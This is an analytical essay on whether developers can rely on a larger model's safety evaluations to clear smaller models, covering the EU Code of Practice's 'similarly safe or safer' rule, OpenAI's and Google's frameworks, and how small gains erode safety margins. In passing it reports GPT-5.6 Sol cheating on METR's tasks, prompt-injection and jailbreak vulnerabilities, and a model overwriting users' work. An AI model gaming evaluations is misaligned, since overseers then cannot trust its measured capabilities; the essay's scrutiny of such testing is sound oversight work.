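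For these models the Code allows a version of what Google did when it relied on a Pro model's tests for Flash. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk if it meets several conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
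- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards or use that would be likely to increase the risk.

The developer must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information. The reference model must normally have passed the Code's full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. The developer must also know the reference model well. It can assume it meets this requirement for its own models, but not for a competitor's.

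The benchmark condition is stricter than Google's phrase "no material increase" suggests, and a model does not meet it just by being smaller. To use Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google would have to show that the newer model's benchmark gains were irrelevant to the risk or negligible. The same question would arise for o4-mini, which outperformed o3 at replicating research papers.

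The concessions mainly reduce outside scrutiny. The developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects before release, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers the same access afterwards. It can also skip some of the six-monthly updates to its report on the model. But it must still carry out its own risk assessment, so it can't refer to a larger model's assessment instead, and it must explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

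The AI Office receives the full report, and the public may see only a summary. A developer could therefore meet its European obligations for a small model without publishing anything as detailed as the system card for Haiku 4.5.

### Legal thresholds and OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI separates its legal duties from its own safety rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that California or EU law covers, so it depends on those laws' compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". The two frameworks may also define catastrophic risk differently.

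The Governance Framework adopts the EU's concession for similar models. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, if its capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. When it releases an updated model, it may also run lighter tests to check whether the report or safeguards need to change.

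A small model can therefore be below every legal threshold and still get a High rating. GPT-5.6 Luna has that rating in two areas, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute. If that figure is below 10^25 and the Commission has not designated the model, the public evidence about Luna's dangerous capabilities exists because of OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change on its own.

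## When a larger model's test results can stand in for a smaller model's

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each used a larger model's results to draw conclusions about a smaller one, usually with only a sentence or two of explanation. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The developer tested the reference model in full and found it below the capability threshold.
2. The smaller model is no more capable than the reference model in any relevant area of risk.
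3. The developer worked equally hard to draw out both models' abilities.
4. The smaller model's behaviour and safeguards are at least as good.
5. The smaller model's deployment adds no new risk.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the smaller model is below the same threshold. A developer needs all five to show that it is no riskier overall.

### What evidence each premise needs

The reference model's result must be clear, and the developer must state which threshold it applies to. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the simulated attacks, so it was a sound reference for Google's critical level in cybersecurity, but it had already reached the alert threshold and so was not a sound reference for that one.

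Some results are too uncertain to extend to another model. Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR used other evidence to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research. A reader could infer very little about Terra from Sol's time horizon alone.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) doesn't require a full assessment of a reference model if the model was already on the market when the EU published the Code in July 2025 and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card three months before the Code was published, would meet the date condition.

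To show that the smaller model is no more capable than the larger one, a developer needs scores for both models in each area of risk, because a model's rank can change even between related tests. In scores published by Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.6 Flash was 18 points behind a competitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, on long software projects but 16 points ahead in machine-learning competitions. OpenAI compared four models on two biology tests for the Critical threshold, and GPT-5.5 Pro was the best at designing DNA sequences (16.5%) but the worst at predicting which proteins bind to a target (0.0%).

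The premise that the larger model is at least as capable held for GPT-5.6 in hacking, where the largest of Sol, Terra and Luna scored highest and the smallest scored lowest. It was doubtful for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which beat its reference model on every benchmark Google published for both. It would have been false for o4-mini, which scored higher than o3 at replicating research papers.

A little algebra shows why equal effort matters. Put both models and the threshold on one scale. Let T be the threshold, r the reference model's score, s the smaller model's score, and u the amount by which testing underestimates the smaller model. The smaller model's real ability is then s + u. If s is no higher than r, the real ability is at most r + u, which is below the threshold as long as

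u < T − r

Any ability the tests missed in the smaller model must be less than the reference model's margin. Tests can miss a lot. o3-mini scored 22 points higher on SWE-bench with OpenAI's own tools than with a basic public program, so a comparison using only the public program would have put it safely below o1 and missed the skill behind its higher autonomy rating.

OpenAI describes its capability results as a "lower bound". Under the EU's Code, testers should match the effort that people misusing the model would make, including with tools and fine-tuning. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini with nearly equal effort, putting both through the same hacking tests. It put less effort into testing gpt-oss-20b than the larger gpt-oss model, because it fine-tuned only the larger one as an attacker would.

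Specialised training can also make a small model more dangerous than its ordinary version. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google limited 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version built for security work, to governments and partners because of potential risks. Google launched it the same day as 3.6 Flash, which anyone could use.

For behaviour and safeguards, a developer has to test the smaller model itself and list any protections that differ. Anthropic could show that Sonnet 5.5 had the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. OpenAI could not have shown this for Luna, because it lacked Sol's activation classifiers. Downloaded copies of R1's distilled models had no filter. Behaviour differed too, and hidden instructions succeeded seven times as often against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5.

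In the report that Mowshowitz quotes, METR judged that limited capability does more than alignment to keep current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control, but it expected alignment to matter more as models improve. A developer ruling out catastrophe from a weak model can therefore put less weight on the model's behaviour. Behaviour still matters for everyday harms such as deleted files, which don't require a very capable model.

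Deployment includes who can use a model, in which products and at what price. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of users, the ability to process large volumes quickly and the ease of removing a model's protections. Gemini 3.6 Flash raised few new questions about deployment because Google offered it only in products that already had 3.5 Flash.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a less clear case. Google relied on its tests of 3.7 Flash but also put 3.8 Flash into Google Search's AI Mode, which Google DeepMind doesn't list among the products for 3.7 Flash. The change may have been small in practice, since AI Mode had used 3.5 Flash before. But 3.8 Flash was 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on multilingual safety, and people presumably use Google Search in many languages.

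### When the reference model is above the threshold

If the reference model is below a threshold and the smaller model is weaker, the smaller model is below it too. But if the reference model is above the threshold, the smaller model could be on either side. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, shares Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity but not its High rating for AI self-improvement.

A larger model that falls between two thresholds can only be used to rule out the upper one for a smaller model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rule out Critical hacking ability in Terra and Luna, but it had to test all three to find out whether they were High. Once a larger model reaches the highest threshold, as Astra did, its result can't rule out anything for a smaller model in that area. Larger models' results therefore become less useful for assessing smaller ones as the larger models improve.

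A developer can still avoid the tests by assuming that the smaller model is over the threshold and giving it the flagship's protections. This is cautious about capability, but it may burden users with filters the model doesn't need. Anthropic would have had to put Haiku 4.5 under ASL-3, for example. This approach also works only if the protections are as effective on the smaller model as on the flagship, which the developer would have to test.

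### How small increases add up

The EU and Google both let a developer disregard a capability increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but a series of such increases can use up a safety margin.

Suppose a developer fully tests a model that scores 55 where the threshold is 70, a margin of 15 points. It then releases five more models, each 4 points better than the last, and compares each one only with its predecessor:

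| Model | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over the tested model | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 55 | – | – | 15 |
| Release 1 | 59 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Release 2 | 63 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Release 3 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Release 4 | 71 | 4 | 16 | −1 |
| Release 5 | 75 | 4 | 20 | −5 |

The fourth release passes the threshold, although no comparison showed a gain of more than 4 points. If each release gains g points and the margin is m, the models reach the threshold once the number of releases is at least m/g, which is 3.75 here.

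The developer might not even notice the individual gains. If each model answers its own sample of 100 questions and gets about 60% right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. A gain of 4 points is well within that, so the developer could honestly call it negligible every time. It would need about 1,200 questions per model to bring the standard error down to 2 points. The fourth release's 16-point gain over the tested model is more than twice the standard error, so even the 100-question test would probably detect it. This is a good reason to compare every release with the last fully tested model as well as with its predecessor.

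The Code offers some protection by requiring that a newer reference model has completed the full assessment. On a strict reading, a model that a developer cleared only by comparison therefore can't become the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. Models that depended on the old reference could apparently stay on sale in the meantime.

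Google had tested every reference model it used for the Flash series, so it avoided the simplest version of this problem. But its argument about Gemini 3 Flash and weapons still relied on two inferences, one from an early version of Gemini 3 Pro to the final version, and another from the final version to Flash.

The margin can also shrink between one reference model and the next. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces a passage in which Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than 3 Pro, though still below the critical level. The passage includes no figure for the increase, so readers can't tell how much margin was left for the four smaller models that relied on 3.1 Pro.

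### Who favours which approach

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to requiring a separate report for every model size, since it called for a model card even for models well short of the frontier. In New York, Alex Bores wanted separate testing and records for expensive distilled models, but not published results.

When OpenAI defended its GPT-4.1 release, it argued that reports are needed only where capability is new. Google's check for material changes in capability rests on a similar idea. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the AI governance group GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google's framework allows outside involvement "as needed" but doesn't specify when it is needed.

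The criticism also applies to OpenAI's approach, because there too the company that would have to write the report decides whether the capability is new enough to need one. A capability test also can't reveal a behavioural problem such as GPT-4.1's vulnerability to jailbreaks.

Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explained the reasoning for one main assessment per model family in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). He gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, the Code leaves "very few specific things to do" for them. Most of the effort then goes into the model most likely to be dangerous. However, the example assumes that Opus is the most dangerous of the three in every area of risk.

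METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and the framework doesn't necessarily represent METR's own view. It allows lighter tests and less outside evaluation only for the specific risks where the developer has shown that the new model is similar to the reference model. The developer must fully assess the other risks and record its reasons for each decision. For example, the developer could rely on its flagship model's results for a smaller model's weapons risks, but have to test the smaller model itself for hacking.

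Mowshowitz would accept less than a report for some models, but he objected that OpenAI had not offered even a sentence about its testing of GPT-4.1. That would at least have given outsiders a claim they could hold OpenAI to.

### The case for lighter documentation

Much of a full report on a small model would repeat work the developer has already done. For example, repeating OpenAI's hardest hacking test on Luna would probably have added little, since Sol had fallen short of Critical and Luna was weaker on the other hacking tests. But behavioural test results for one model size often don't apply to another.

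Testing also takes time, and the Code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 14 working days after 3.7 Flash, so an assessment of that length would not have fit between the two releases. But a developer can start testing a model before releasing the previous one, and can reuse much of the work. For example, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists to set a human baseline for one of its biology tests and 12 for another. It can compare every new model with those baselines, and running the same questions on a model of another size mainly takes computing time.

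Expert testers are harder to replace. Under the Code, outside evaluators should have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. The Code also covers cases where a developer can't find any, even after a public call lasting 20 working days. If few are available, it makes sense for them to start with the flagship, as all five outside organisations did with GPT-5.6. They could still spend a few days on a smaller model that many people use, or on one whose automated results are unexpectedly high.

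Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic run their detailed tests on each other's models, mainly to make the results easier to compare. This would also give smaller models some outside testing, but only if the companies included them. In 2025, they left out GPT-4.1 mini and nano.

Finally, delaying a release can cause harm. OpenAI objected to making the government's limited preview of GPT-5.6 a permanent practice because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Mowshowitz thought it would "absolutely" have been fine to release Terra and Luna without waiting. Both were discussing restrictions on access, not safety reports, but the point applies to any requirement that delays a release.

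Delaying a release does the most harm when the new model is safer than the one it replaces. Haiku 5.5 resisted hidden instructions far better than Haiku 4.5, so a long delay would have kept customers on a much more vulnerable model. A developer can shorten the delay by publishing the automated results at launch and the slower work later, roughly as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is harder to justify for a model close to a threshold, and it isn't an option for open weights, which a developer can't take back.

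### Four ways to document a smaller model

A developer can choose between a full report, a short report limited to rule-out evaluations, one card for the whole family, and reliance on a larger model with a published comparison in each area of risk. These companies don't publish what their safety reports cost, so the table describes the work involved:

| Option | Cost | Problems it would have revealed | Problems it could miss |
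|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | All capability and behavioural tests, expert red-teaming and outside evaluation | o3-mini's higher autonomy rating; GPT-4.1's weakness against jailbreaks; whether Gemini 3.6 Flash had reached the alert threshold for weapons | Anything the developer leaves out, such as outside tests of o3-mini's autonomy |
| Short rule-out report | Automated capability tests and a little expert time | o3-mini's skill with tools; signs that Gemini 3.6 Flash was nearing the alert threshold for weapons | GPT-4.1's weakness against jailbreaks; gpt-oss-20b's difficulty keeping a secret |
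| Family card | Behavioural tests on every size, with the most demanding capability tests on the flagship only | gpt-oss-20b's difficulty keeping a secret; Luna's tendency to overwrite users' work; Luna's missing classifiers | A smaller model's lead on a test that only the flagship took, as could have happened with o4-mini and research papers |
| Reliance with a published comparison | Light tests of both models in each area of risk, and a list of differences in safeguards and deployment | How Gemini 3.6 Flash compared with 3.1 Pro on Google's own machine-learning tests; Luna's missing classifiers | GPT-4.1's weakness against jailbreaks, unless the comparison covers behaviour; abilities that light tests don't draw out |

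Developers already combine these. The Haiku 4.5 card, for example, paired rule-out evaluations with much broader behavioural tests.

A family card can go out of date when the developer updates the sizes separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, covers new versions of Sol and Luna but not Terra. For comparisons between models, the Code treats each version separately, so a result for July's Luna doesn't automatically apply to August's.

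A published comparison would be most useful if it gave, for each area of risk, the threshold, both models' scores, the tools and number of attempts each model had, and the total gain since the last full assessment. Readers could then check whether a run of small increases had used up the margin below the threshold. The EU doesn't require developers to publish any of this. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* exempts developers from publishing even a summary of their report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.
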